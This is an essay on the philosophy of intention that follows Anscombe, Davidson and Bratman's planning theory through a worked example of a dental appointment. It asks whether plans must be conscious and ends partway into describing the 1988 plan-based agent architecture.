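# Intentions as plans, and whether plans must be conscious to guide action

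## What an intention is, and the first modern theories, 1957–1978

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something. Philosophers of action study intentions because they connect what people think with what they do. A person's intentions explain why she is crossing the street, help others predict where she will be next week, and affect how much blame she deserves if things go wrong. Since the 1980s many of these philosophers, following Michael Bratman, have treated intentions as plans, meaning commitments that are usually partial and whose steps the person fills in later. Over the same decades psychologists and neuroscientists reported experiments suggesting that much of what starts and guides action happens without awareness. Whether those experiments challenge the view of people as planners depends on what plans must do and which of those functions require consciousness.

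On Monday Nora, who has a sore tooth, decides to see a dentist and books an appointment for two o'clock on Friday. For most of the week she is asleep or thinking about other things. At half past one on Friday she gets up from her desk and drives across town, making small corrections to the wheel that she could not describe afterwards. Whether her plan has to be conscious is a separate question at each of four points: when she forms it, while she keeps it (at least now and then), when it gets her out of her chair, and while it guides her hands. The answers may well differ. If people turn out to begin simple movements before they are aware of deciding to move, that finding would be relevant to Nora's getting up on Friday but hardly to her decision on Monday.

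### Some distinctions

Intending is more than wanting. Nora also wants to spend Friday afternoon in the park, and she can reasonably have both desires, but she cannot sensibly be settled on both outings once she sees that they clash. Intending also differs from predicting. She may correctly expect to flinch when the drill starts without intending to flinch.

On Monday her intention was distal, or future-directed, because it concerned something four days away. At half past one on Friday she has a proximal, or present-directed, intention to get up now. For most of the week the distal intention is a standing state, which persists while she sleeps or works, much as her belief that Paris is in France does. An occurrent state is an event in the mind at a given moment, such as her thought of the dentist on Wednesday. Older theories of the will relied on one kind of occurrent state, the volition,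 which starts and guides an action.

We also distinguish what we ascribe to Nora from what we ascribe to processes inside her. Deciding and driving are things Nora does, so they belong to the personal level. The process in her nervous system that turns the sight of a bend into pressure on the wheel is subpersonal. We need an argument to get from "a process in Nora began the movement before she was aware of it" to "Nora did not begin it", though it is easy to infer the second from the first without one.

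The word "conscious" causes the most confusion because it can mean at least three things. An intention may be experienced, as when someone lying in a cold bedroom feels herself resolve to get up. It may be available, meaning that the person can report it and use it in reasoning, whatever she is feeling. Nora's plan is available on Tuesday, when a colleague suggests lunch on Friday and she says she can't. Or the person may represent the intention as a state of her own, thinking "I intend to go" as well as thinking of going. A small child who hides a biscuit for later may have an available plan without having any thoughts about her intentions.

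### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

The modern debate begins with *Intention* (1957), a short book by the British philosopher Anscombe. She started from three uses of the word. We express intentions for the future ("I'm going to see a dentist"), we describe actions as intentional, and we speak of the intention with which someone acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task of the philosophy of intention is to show how these three uses are related.

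Anscombe began with intentional action. She proposed that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause, not a reason of this kind. The question still applies when someone answers "For no particular reason". Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" refuses the question, so a man who is surprised to learn that he is sawing a plank was not sawing it intentionally.

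The same action has many descriptions, and the agent may know it under only some of them. In Anscombe's example, a man working a pump handle is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, filling a house's supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. The descriptions under which he acts intentionally form an order, since he moves his arm to pump and pumps to fill the supply. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is still poisoning the people in the house, but not intentionally.

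Anscombe argued that the man can say he is pumping without looking at his arm. She called this knowledge without observation, and thought people also have it of some movements that aren't intentional. A person knows in the same way that her leg jerked as she was dropping off to sleep, though she doesn't know in this way what made it jerk. In intentional action the knowledge is also practical, which Anscombe explained with a shopping list. A man goes round a shop buying what is on his list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas a mismatch with the detective's list is a mistake in what the detective wrote. An agent's knowledge of her own action is like the shopper's list, and Anscombe described it, in a phrase from Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands".

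On this view, awareness is part of intentional action itself, not a signal that arrives before or after it. The awareness Anscombe required is closest to availability, since the agent must be able to answer when asked why she is acting. She did not mean an experience. She thought introspection useless for explaining intention, denied that some extra feature present at the time makes an action intentional, and argued against locating the real intention in an inner act that sets the body moving. An experiment showing that people seldom feel themselves willing anything would therefore not refute her account. On the same account, what Nora did with her hands outside the bakery was intentional under the description "driving to the dentist" but not under "turning the wheel two degrees to the left", because if asked why she turned it, she would say she hadn't known she did.

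### Davidson on reasons and causes

Anscombe and many of her contemporaries denied that a reason for acting is a cause of the action. In his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it is a cause, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning the consensus.

In the paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) argues that someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" (a desire, a sense of duty, even a passing whim) towards actions with a certain property, and believes that this action, under some description, has that property. He calls the attitude and belief together the primary reason. For example, I flip a switch because I want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do so. Without knowing it, I also alert a prowler. Flipping the switch and alerting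 the prowler are one action under two descriptions, and my reason explains it only under the first.

Someone like Anscombe could agree with much of Davidson's account up to this point. His argument that reasons are causes depends on what "because" means when we explain an action. A person can have a reason for an action and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose that at half past one on Friday Nora also wants to avoid her manager, who is walking towards her desk. Either desire would make sense of her leaving. If she left only because of the tooth, something must connect that desire, and not the other, with her leaving. Davidson saw no candidate except causation.

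Davidson's theory therefore does not treat intentions as separate items. When James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, Davidson wrote, "the intention" redescribes his churchgoing in terms of something he favours and something he believes, and does not name a state or event in James. The theory requires desires, beliefs and actions, but not acts of will or awareness. Davidson later made the point about awareness explicit. People often act without deliberating, he wrote, and it is enough that they have attitudes from which they could have reasoned to the action, had they been aware of them and had the time. A desire can cause Nora to leave her desk, and be her reason for leaving, without her noticing the desire.

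The causal theory has a well-known problem. A man intends to shake as a signal to an accomplice, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. The right attitude has caused the right movement, but he did not shake intentionally. Davidson had to add that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way". In 1963 he thought he could eventually define that way without circularity, but by 1978 he no longer thought so.

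By then Davidson had also changed his mind about intention. His 1978 essay "Intending" is about what he called pure intending, which may involve no action at all. Someone can intend to build a squirrel house without building one, trying to, or taking any step towards it. There is no action here for the phrase "with the intention of" to redescribe, so the intention has to be a state of some kind. Having accepted such states, Davidson saw no reason to deny that they are present in ordinary action too. Someone writing the word "action" has to write the letter "a" first, and their attitude to the rest of the word as they write that letter is hardly different from the intention they had a moment earlier. Davidson had expected intending to be easy to explain in terms of the other two uses of "intention", but he found it the hardest of the three and came to think it basic.

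Davidson thought that describing how an agent forms an intention sheds little light on what kind of state an intention is. He preferred to speak of coming to have an intention, a change that may happen "so slowly or unnoticed that the agent cannot say when it happens". He made this remark in passing, but it implies that a plan can form without the person being aware of it. He also rejected the idea that intending is a silent promise or command to oneself. Someone who simply changes her mind normally doesn't owe herself an explanation, as she would owe one to another person for breaking a promise.

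Davidson also argued that intending to do something is not the same as believing that one will do it, though the view he rejected has had able defenders since. His counterexample became the most discussed case in the field. A man presses hard on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He does not know, or believe with any confidence, that the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, Davidson said, he is intentionally making ten copies. Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, credits Davidson with a second argument, that reasons for intending differ from reasons for believing. I intend to get up early because I have a seminar to prepare, but I believe that I will because the alarm clock is reliable. Speaks adds a more obvious point of his own, that an unwilling addict can believe that he will take the drug without intending to.

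Davidson's answer was that an intention is a judgment of value. He thought wanting was one too, but only a partial one. For example, going to the dentist is desirable in so far as it would stop the pain, and undesirable in so far as it costs money. A person can hold dozens of such judgments for and against the same action. An intention is an "all-out" judgment in favour of the action, with no "in so far as", given everything the person believes about her situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports that most philosophers of action now share Davidson's later view that intentions are not just combinations of desires and beliefs. Far fewer have accepted that they are judgments of value.

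### Does acting intentionally require knowledge?

Davidson's carbon copier also counted against Anscombe, since he seems to do intentionally what he does not know he is doing. For decades most philosophers took the case as decisive. Davidson kept a weaker condition, that the agent must know what he is doing under at least one description. The copier meets this condition because he knows that he is pressing hard on the paper.

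Anscombe's recent defenders point to the grammar of "is doing". A woman can be crossing the road even if a bus will hit her before she reaches the other side. A man can be making ten copies, and know it, even if his first attempt fails, provided he can check the sheets and try again. Michael Thompson compares a man who has only one try and no way to check to someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins. The winner may have wanted to win, but winning was not an intentional action of the sort Anscombe was writing about. But in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity* (2020), Piñeros Glasscock mentions online surveys he ran, in which people generally said that agents in such cases act intentionally but without knowledge. He still regards the exchange as a stalemate, because it can be reasonable to accept a theory that conflicts with intuitions about odd cases if the theory has enough other support.

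His own objection is meant to avoid intuitions of that sort. He adapts an argument that Timothy Williamson published in 2000 against the idea that people can always tell whether they feel cold. Hades, ruler of the Greek underworld, gives Sisyphus a mop and orders him to clean the floors with river water. At noon the water is clear. It gets dirtier by imperceptible degrees, and by midnight it is filthier than the floors. Sisyphus mops throughout, with full attention. At noon he is intentionally cleaning the floors and knows it; at midnight he is only spreading filth, and he knows that too. Now divide the twelve hours into milliseconds and add two principles:

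- Knowledge condition: if Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at a given moment, he knows at that moment that he is intentionally cleaning them.
- Margin for error: if he knows at a given moment that he is intentionally cleaning the floors, then he is still intentionally cleaning them a millisecond later.

He is intentionally cleaning the floors at noon, so by the knowledge condition he knows that he is. By the margin for error, he is therefore still intentionally cleaning them one millisecond later. Repeating these two steps about 43 million times leads to the conclusion that he is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight. That is false, so we must reject one of the principles.

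The case for keeping the margin for error is that knowledge excludes luck. A traveller in a valley full of fake barns who happens to look at the only real one does not know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same of the fakes. Sisyphus cannot tell one millisecond from the next, so if his cleaning were about to stop, his belief that he is cleaning would be true by luck. A follower of Anscombe might answer that practical knowledge is different because it brings about the thing known. Piñeros Glasscock replies with a character from Anscombe's own book, a director who puts up a building he cannot see purely by giving orders. If the electrician obeys every order but all the other workers ignore them, the director's beliefs about the wiring are true only by luck. Sisyphus's intention can settle what he is trying to do, but how dirty the water is does not depend on it.

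In *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, Beddor and Pavese accept the argument but defend a weaker claim, that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing but need not know that she is doing it intentionally. This breaks the chain, because if Sisyphus knows at noon that he is cleaning, it follows that he is cleaning a millisecond later, but not that he is then cleaning intentionally, so the knowledge condition can't be applied to that later moment. Their view implies that at some moment in the afternoon or evening Sisyphus goes on cleaning the floors but stops doing so intentionally, only because he no longer knows that he is cleaning them. Beddor and Pavese must also deny that any kind of action is always intentional. Anscombe thought greeting was such an action, and if she was right, a tired doorman whose greetings get feebler through the day would restart the chain. They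 answer with the example of Glen, a traveller whose taxi driver tells him as a prank that the locals greet each other by waving the left hand. In fact they wave the right, and waving the left is an insult. Glen means to wave his left hand but mixes up his hands and waves the right. Beddor and Pavese say that he has greeted his acquaintance by accident.

Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis, in *Essentially Intentional Action*, find this unacceptable. They argue that it makes no sense to say that someone was walking intentionally but was not intentionally walking intentionally, so at least some actions can only be intentional. They would rather give up the knowledge condition, and they offer a counterexample to it that does not rely on borderline moments. A man goes out in the dark to refill his house's water supply. His landlord has told him that the pump works. It does, but the landlord often lies,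 so the man does not know that it works or that he is refilling anything. Yet surely he is refilling the supply intentionally. Piñeros Glasscock has answered his critics in a further paper. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, his argument does not require actions that are always intentional.

The pump seems to me the stronger objection of the two, partly because it is so ordinary.

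It does not challenge Davidson's weaker condition, though. The man at the pump knows that he is working the handle, as the copier knows that he is pressing on the page. Piñeros Glasscock challenges that condition too. In his example, an exhausted patient agrees to keep moving her finger for as long as she can. Her commitment weakens gradually until she falls asleep, and he argues that at some point before then she is still trying to move the finger but no longer knows that she is trying. If he is right, no description of an action is guaranteed to be one the agent knows. But his example concerns someone falling asleep, and he thinks the will normally gives us knowledge of what we are doing, much as perception normally gives us knowledge of what is in front of us.

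Very little of this concerns experience. Beddor and Pavese say that a person need not have the required knowledge consciously in mind, since a skilled athlete may be only implicitly aware of her movements. If their view is correct, people who act intentionally have some knowledge of what they are doing, but it would not follow that they feel anything or think about their own intentions.

### Between Monday and Friday

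Sisyphus, the copier and the man at the pump are in the middle of doing something, but Nora on Tuesday is doing nothing about her tooth. Anscombe returned to intention for the future only in the last three sections of her book, where she held that her account of present action also applies to it. On her view, "I'm going to see the dentist" expresses an intention if the question "Why?" applies to it. Some of her followers, including Thompson, go further and hold that someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday has, in a thin sense, already begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficult case for them, a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparation.

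Davidson did give future intention a state of its own, but he treated that state as a verdict that ends deliberation. Nora continues to deliberate after Monday. Because she is going to the dentist on Friday, she turns down the lunch, works out whether to drive or take the bus, and asks someone to cover for her at two. She does not reconsider each morning whether to go, but reasons from her intention as something already fixed. Neither Anscombe nor Davidson said much about this kind of reasoning, which Bratman would make the centre of his case against reducing intention to desire and belief.

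## Bratman's planning theory, 1981–1999

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, published the first paper of his planning theory in 1981 and set out the full theory in the book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He started with intentions for the future, where Anscombe had finished. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) bases this choice partly on how people talk. We speak of intending mainly when the action is still to come. Someone who is already turning the key would hardly say that she intends to start the car, since she is starting it. Bratman therefore proposed to study intentions for the future first and to ask what difference they make to someone who is not yet acting on them.

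### Why make plans at all?

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people plan ahead instead of leaving every decision until the moment of action. The first is that deliberation takes time and attention, which may be scarce when that moment comes. If Nora decides on Monday, when she has ten quiet minutes, to see the dentist on Friday, Monday's thinking determines what she does on Friday. The second reason is that her activities have to fit together and fit with what other people do. Because she decides early, the dentist can keep two o'clock free for her and a colleague can agree to cover her work.

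In *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994), Bratman says that people need plans for complex coordination partly because they can attend to and work out only so much. He also restricts the theory to creatures that have this need and can meet it. Cats and mice act for purposes, but desires and beliefs may be enough to explain what they do. Normal adult humans also settle things in advance, and his theory is about that further ability.

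### The two sides of commitment

In his 1987 book, Bratman says that intending involves a characteristic kind of commitment. *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (Alonso 2024) describes the two sides of this commitment, citing pages 15 to 17 of the book. The first side concerns action. If Nora still has her intention at half past one on Friday, sees that it is time, and nothing interferes, she will normally at least try to go. Her desire to spend the afternoon in the park is weaker in this respect. She can have it all week and make no move towards the park on Friday, and there need be nothing wrong with the desire.

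The second side of commitment concerns reasoning. Nora treats the question of whether to go to the park as settled, and she is disposed to work out how to get there. Her desire to go doesn't settle that question, so it gives her no reason to look up opening times. Both sides matter to the theory. A craving can send someone to the fridge without having shaped any plans beforehand, so it has something like the first side without the second.

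"Commitment" here is a technical term for a cluster of dispositions that someone can have without having promised anything or feeling especially determined. Alonso argues that everyday commitment is stronger, because a committed person keeps going even when she acquires some good reasons to stop.

### What a plan does between Monday and Friday

When Nora decides on Monday, she stops deliberating about whether to go. She can decide even if her reasons are evenly balanced. If two dentists are equally good, cheap and close, she can pick one and plan around it from then on.

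Her decision also means she has to work out how to get there. Bratman's example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which raises the problem of getting from the hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, a cab or a bus. But he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine. He then compares the cab and the bus on speed, convenience and cost. His plan to fly makes all three options relevant, and his plan to meet his friend then acts as what Bratman calls a "filter of admissibility" by excluding one of them.

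A worked example shows how much thinking this can save. Suppose that Nora's appointment lasts an hour and the drive takes half an hour each way, so that she will be away from 1:30 to 3:30. By Tuesday six other one-hour engagements have come up for Friday afternoon:

| Starts at | Engagements | Compatible with the dentist? |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Lunch with a colleague; a training session | No |
| 2:00 | A sales meeting; a swim | No |
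| 3:00 | A talk | No |
| 4:00 | A call to a client | Yes |

If she needs six minutes to weigh an engagement, considering all six would take her 36 minutes. Because the dentist appointment is fixed, she can decline five without asking how good they are and spend six minutes considering the call. The saving is greater if she compares whole afternoons. Without the appointment, she has three choices at one o'clock (lunch, training or neither), three at two, two at three and two at four, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 possible afternoons. The appointment reduces these to two, with or without the call.

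Her other plans narrow down the means. She has agreed to answer the phones until quarter past one, which rules out the bus, because it takes fifty minutes and she would have to leave at ten past. That leaves her car and a taxi. Parking costs £6 and the taxi £20, so she will drive.

Nora saves more time by not reopening the main question. If a proper review of whether to go takes a quarter of an hour, doing one every morning from Tuesday to Friday would take her an hour. She would also have to tell her colleague each day that the arrangement was still in doubt. Bratman writes on page 16 of the 1987 book that an intention "resists reconsideration: it has a characteristic stability or inertia", a passage that Makowski (2016) quotes in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*. On the next page, Bratman adds that keeping the intention is the "default option".

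On Friday the plan also controls what Nora does, both in getting her started and in how she responds if something goes wrong. Bratman notes that someone who plans to take a cab at six and misses the first one will try to get another. Similarly, if Nora's car won't start, she will look for a taxi.

Her intention provides what Bratman calls a "framework reason". This reason affects which options she has to consider, but it isn't an extra reason for going to the dentist on top of the toothache. Its authority depends on how well the whole practice of planning serves her rational desires in the long run.

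### The norms

Bratman connects these roles with demands of rationality. A planner who fails to meet them is open to criticism, though each demand holds only other things being equal. The first three come from *Two Faces of Intention*, and the other two from *Planning and the Stability of Intention*:

- Consistency among intentions: it should be possible to put all of a person's intentions together into one overall plan that could be carried out in full. Bratman calls this weak consistency.
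- Consistency with beliefs: it should be possible to carry out that overall plan while all of the person's beliefs are true. He calls this strong consistency.
- Agglomeration: if a person rationally intends A and rationally intends B, it should not be irrational for her to intend both A and B. Later writers use this name for the demand.
- Means-end coherence: a person should fill in her plans with sub-plans about means that are at least as extensive as she believes she now needs in order to do what she plans.
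- Stability: a person should not normally reconsider an intention without a relevant change in her beliefs or desires, and sometimes not even then.

Suppose that Nora intends to see the dentist at two on Friday and to collect a parcel across town at quarter to three. These intentions are weakly consistent because they do not contradict each other, but they are not strongly consistent because she believes that the appointment lasts an hour. Means-end coherence depends on the time. There is nothing wrong with Nora's plan if she has no idea on Monday how she will get to the dentist, but it is incoherent if she still has no idea at 1:25 on Friday.

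Strong consistency does not require Nora to believe she will succeed. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home, while knowing he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, so his intention is still consistent with his beliefs.

Bratman rejects the weaker requirement that one believe one is more likely than not to do what one intends, because such beliefs do not combine. Suppose Nora gives herself a 60 per cent chance of reaching the dentist and a 60 per cent chance of finishing a report that day, and the two are independent. Her chance of doing both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. On the weaker requirement, she could rationally intend to do each, but not intend to do both. That would defeat the purpose of intentions, which is to combine into larger plans.

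Bratman justified all these norms on practical grounds, since plans that met them would serve coordination better. Philosophers later disputed whether usefulness is a sufficient ground, and according to Stone's 2019 review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman eventually added a second justification based on what it takes to govern one's own life.

### The case against reduction

Philosophers such as Robert Audi had tried to analyse an intention as a complex of desires and beliefs. Bratman called his own argument against them "only indirect". He described what intentions do and argued that, if his description was plausible, there was less reason to think that desires and beliefs could do the same things. Unlike intentions, ordinary desires do not have to be consistent, do not end deliberation, and do not set off a search for means. When Nora picks one of two equally good dentists,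 how much she wants to see either of them need not change, but what she goes on to plan does.

A defender of reduction can reply that Nora's beliefs about what she will do have changed. The case of the absent-minded cyclist is meant to block this reply, since he intends to stop without believing that he will. Speaks (2004) observes in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* that such arguments show an intention is not a simple desire or a simple belief, but that it isn't obvious they rule out every complex combination of the two. He also mentions Gilbert Harman's answer that nobody has ever produced a plausible analysis of intention as such a combination.

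Bratman's argument is therefore much better evidence that planning has a role of its own than that intentions can't be reduced to other mental states. For many purposes the first point is enough. Cariani remarks in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024) that a designer of planning software has good reason to represent intentions separately even if they turn out to be reducible. In 1994, Bratman himself concluded only that little reason remains to attempt a reduction once the planning account is in place.

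### Two video games

Bratman uses an example to reject what he calls the Simple View, that people who do something intentionally must intend to do exactly that. The view is a natural one if intentions are separate states. In the example, an ambidextrous player plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and in each he guides a missile towards a target. He gets a reward for hitting either target. He knows that the machines are linked and that the games will shut down if both targets are about to be hit at once, so he can hit either target but not both.

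It is still sensible for him to play both games. Suppose that he has a 30 per cent chance of hitting each target, that the chances are independent, and that he gets nothing whenever both shots would have been good. By playing one game he wins 30 per cent of the time. By playing both, he wins when exactly one shot is good, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent of the time. So he plays both, and by skill he hits target 1. The argument then runs as follows:

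1. He hits target 1 intentionally.
2. His attitudes to the two targets are alike, so if he intends to hit target 1, he also intends to hit target 2.
3. He knows that he cannot hit both, so intending to hit each would violate strong consistency and make him irrational.
4. He is not irrational.

So he does not intend to hit target 1, although he hits it intentionally. He must intend something, perhaps to try to hit each target or to hit one of the two.

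Bratman considers several replies open to a defender of the Simple View. One is that strong consistency applies only to intentions for the future. But the player may have planned his games that morning as part of his day, and those intentions remain part of his larger plan when he starts to play. Another is that all the player does intentionally is hit one of the two targets, rather than target 1 or target 2 in particular. Bratman points out that the player watches each target separately and corrects each missile by what he sees. He stops aiming at target 1 because he sees that he has hit target 1.

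The objection Speaks finds most plausible is that consistency might sometimes give way to other considerations. A careful author believes every statement in her book, and also reasonably believes that the book contains an error. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she doesn't seem irrational. If she isn't, the player might also be allowed two intentions that he cannot fulfil together, since he stands to gain from them. Bratman replies that the player doesn't need them, because it is enough to try to hit each target. But Speaks notes that those who think hitting a target intentionally requires an intention to hit it will probably think that trying to hit it does too.

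The author's case is not quite parallel, because nobody has to carry out a set of beliefs, whereas plans that cannot be carried out together are of little use for coordination. Still, the video game example alone probably won't persuade a determined opponent. Speaks is more impressed by a later case in the same paper, in which someone runs a marathon knowing that it will wear down her shoes. If the shoes are a family heirloom and she consciously notes the wear, Bratman thinks most of us would say that she wears them down intentionally. But she does not look for ways to wear them down, and if they lasted surprisingly well, she wouldn't scuff them herself. Wearing them down is not part of her plan, so she does not intend it.

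His explanation is that we classify actions as intentional partly to hold people responsible for them, whereas we ascribe intentions to explain how people reason and act, so the two classifications needn't coincide. He calls the things that a person might do intentionally in carrying out an intention its "motivational potential", and admits that the phrase is a placeholder for a fuller theory. For the video games, he suggests that such a theory would roughly hold that a person does A intentionally if she wants to do A and for that reason intends to try, does A in carrying out that intention and in the way she was trying to, and succeeds through the relevant skills.

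### Volitions and movements

Bratman uses the same example to argue that an intention to act now is not a volition, in the older sense of an occurrent state that starts an action. If intentional action always involves willing that very action, then the player wills to hit target 1 and wills to hit target 2 without being irrational. Intending to hit each target, however, would be irrational. So these volitions, if they exist, are not present-directed intentions. Bratman leaves open whether there are volitions of some separate kind.

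A decade later, Bratman made a similar point about movement in *Moore on Intention and Volition*. The legal philosopher Michael Moore held that every voluntary act is caused partly by an intention to move one's body in a particular way. Bratman agrees that something must start, monitor and correct the detailed movements by which a person opens a window, and that this may well involve representations of the movements. But he denies that these representations have to be intentions, and compares them with perception. When someone sees a straight stick half in water, she has a sensory representation of a bent stick even if she doesn't believe the stick is bent. Similarly, something in a person may represent a movement and help to produce it without being part of her planning. Someone who is sure that his arm is paralysed can still try to raise it, which suggests that he can have a representation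 directed at the movement while believing that it won't happen.

Bratman was less certain about quick, unplanned actions. Someone who catches a ball thrown to them unexpectedly isn't merely acting by reflex, as they would be in blinking. In 1984 he said that the person catches it intentionally, but wondered whether they need have intended anything. In 1994 he suggested that such actions may be voluntary and goal-directed without being either intentional or unintentional, but said he was unsure.

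### Keeping a plan one would not now choose

Stability raises a problem that the other norms do not. Suppose that on Thursday Nora hears of another dentist who is nearer her office and also free at two. She would choose this dentist if she had not already made an appointment. Is it rational for her to keep her original appointment?

Davidson had compared an intention with an "interim report", a judgment based on what the person knows so far. He saw no general reason to act on an intention if the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this leaves out the time and effort it takes to reconsider. Nora, for example, might need 25 minutes to find out whether the nearer dentist takes her insurance and to check the change against her other plans. Reconsidering would be worth it if the switch would save her an hour of driving, but not if it would save her only 20 minutes, even though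 she would then change her mind.

But she can't work this out every time, since working it out is itself a form of deliberation. Most of the time, Bratman says, people neither reconsider nor decide not to. They rely on habits that determine which news makes them stop and think. Some news requires her to reconsider, such as learning that the surgery has burned down, because nobody can rationally intend what she believes to be impossible. Other news, such as a further reason for going, normally gives her no cause to reconsider. The habits matter for cases in between, such as when someone on her way to the theatre finds that the tickets cost more than she expected, or learns that a string quartet is playing nearby.

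Bratman answers that we first judge a habit by its expected long-term effect on how well the person can satisfy her rational desires. If the effect is good enough, the habit is reasonable. We then judge the particular case by the habit. If Nora's decision on Monday was reasonable, and a reasonable habit has since kept her from reconsidering it, then it is reasonable for her to keep her intention to see her dentist and to act on it.

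Suppose Nora encounters ten tempting alternatives in a year, each of which takes 25 minutes to investigate. Nine would save her five minutes each, and the tenth would save her two hours. If she investigates them all, she spends 250 minutes to save 165. If she ignores them all, she neither gains nor loses. If she investigates only when an alternative immediately seems much better, and this leads her to the right one, she spends 25 minutes to save 120. The third habit is the best, and it would still be reasonable if it occasionally made her miss something good. Sticking to plans also has benefits not counted here. People are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who usually turns up, and an author can accept the early sacrifices of writing a book if she knows she won't give it up at the first excuse.

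This solution invites an objection that J. J. C. Smart had raised against some utilitarians, who hold that we should judge rules by their consequences and acts by the rules. On their view, if keeping promises is a good rule, one should keep a promise even where breaking it would plainly do more good. Smart called this "superstitious rule-worship". The same objection applied to Nora is that if she values her habit only for its results, she has no reason to follow it when she can see that the results will be worse. Bratman replies that if it is obvious to her that reconsidering would be worth it, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment, she is rationally required to reconsider, so her habits decide only the cases that are not obvious.

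The restriction has a drawback, as Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. It will make you ill but not kill you. In Edward McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether you have the capacity to carry out the plan, and the money is in your account before you have to drink. By the afternoon you have nothing to gain from drinking. McClennen thinks you should be the kind of person who drinks anyway, since only such a person gets the money. A principle of David Gauthier's, which Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, seems to support him. Gauthier holds that it is rational to abide by a commitment if your life will go better than it would have without any commitment, and you would be better off ill for an afternoon with a million dollars than well without it. Bratman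 disagrees. He argues that drinking would obviously be silly once the afternoon comes, so you ought not to drink. If you can foresee this at midnight, you will not get the money.

Bratman kept revising this part of the theory, and later proposed a "No-Regret" condition to explain why some intentions should be stable. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) takes up the idea of a later point of view from which the person looks back on both her decision and her action, but offers a counterexample to his condition.

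Makowski makes a different criticism. In a note to the 1987 book, Bratman assumes for simplicity that people abandon an intention only after reconsidering it in some way, though he admits that in an earthquake he might just drop his plan to play bridge. Makowski replies that smaller upheavals are common, especially in business, politics and travel, and that the theory needs a further norm, which he calls plasticity. Planners in unstable surroundings should deliberately leave their means open and have substitutes ready. He describes a businessman who prepares for a merger, considers nothing else, and loses heavily when the other company withdraws. The example shows the value of having an alternative, but it is weaker evidence for a new norm, because the businessman could have arranged an alternative through ordinary reconsideration. The earthquake example is a stronger objection, because if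 people can drop a plan without thinking it over, an account of reasonable reconsideration does not cover every way in which plans reasonably end.

### Does the theory require consciousness?

In the papers of 1984, 1992 and 1994, Bratman does not say whether intentions must be conscious. He characterises them by what they do, in terms of dispositions to reason and act. A person can have such dispositions while asleep, so this account does not require Nora to be thinking of the dentist on Wednesday night or to feel anything about her plan.

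Bratman comes closest to the question of consciousness when he discusses reconsideration. He writes that people typically keep or reopen their plans in a "non-deliberative fashion", through habits and mechanisms that make some things salient. This is a claim about deliberation, not consciousness. Nora may hear of the nearer dentist, be fully aware of it, and carry on without a second thought. Her response is non-deliberative, but it is not unconscious in any of the usual senses. Bratman also says that an obvious case for changing a plan obliges what he calls a reflective agent, who looks for a justification of both her habits and her particular acts, to reconsider. It is hard to see how the case could be obvious to her if she could not report it or reason from it.

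Bratman explicitly mentions consciousness in his case of the marathon runner. He says that her action is most clearly intentional if she consciously notes that her shoes are wearing down. Noting this affects how we classify her action, but it does not change what she intends.

Alonso goes further, arguing that people form some intentions by unconscious processes and for no reason. He imagines someone who starts to doodle in a coffee shop and returns to her drawing after an interruption. He argues that a state counts as an intention because of what it leads to, so how it began makes no difference. This is his conclusion, not Bratman's, and the example supports only part of it. The doodler plainly hasn't deliberated, but she may have been aware of deciding to pick up the pen.

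The theory seems to need some form of awareness at the moment of action. Bratman writes that a plan to take a cab at six controls what a person does if he sees that it is now six. The absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop but may ride past it because, on automatic pilot, he may not register that this is the place to stop. Bratman does not say what kind of seeing is required. Nora might look at the clock and think "half past one, time to go", or she might register the time as a driver registers a red light and stand up before thinking anything.

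## Plans in computer programs and institutions, 1988–2026

A timer can start a stored routine in a machine that experiences nothing. Nora's getting up at half past one is more complicated, but the comparison raises the question of whether something without consciousness could do everything Bratman thinks plans do. Bratman helped to specify a system of this kind in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988), which describes the design of an artificial agent whose plans limit how much further reasoning it must do. The paper does not mention consciousness.

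### The 1988 architecture

David Israel and Martha Pollack worked on artificial intelligence at SRI International in California. With Bratman, they argued that two research traditions had each dealt with half of a problem. Planning programs could search for actions that would reach a goal, but most were designed as if the world would not change during the search. Decision theorists explained how to choose between options, but assumed that someone had already worked out what the options were. A real agent has to find options and choose between them with limited computing power while the world changes.

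Their design has four stores of information: beliefs, desires, the plans the agent has adopted, and a plan library. The library holds recipes, which are beliefs about what actions would have what effects in what conditions. Having a recipe for replacing a screen is different from intending to replace one. The agent then reasons in five steps:

1. The means-end reasoner takes an adopted plan that is still incomplete and proposes ways to fill it in. It can wait, but only until the plan is about to fail for lack of means.
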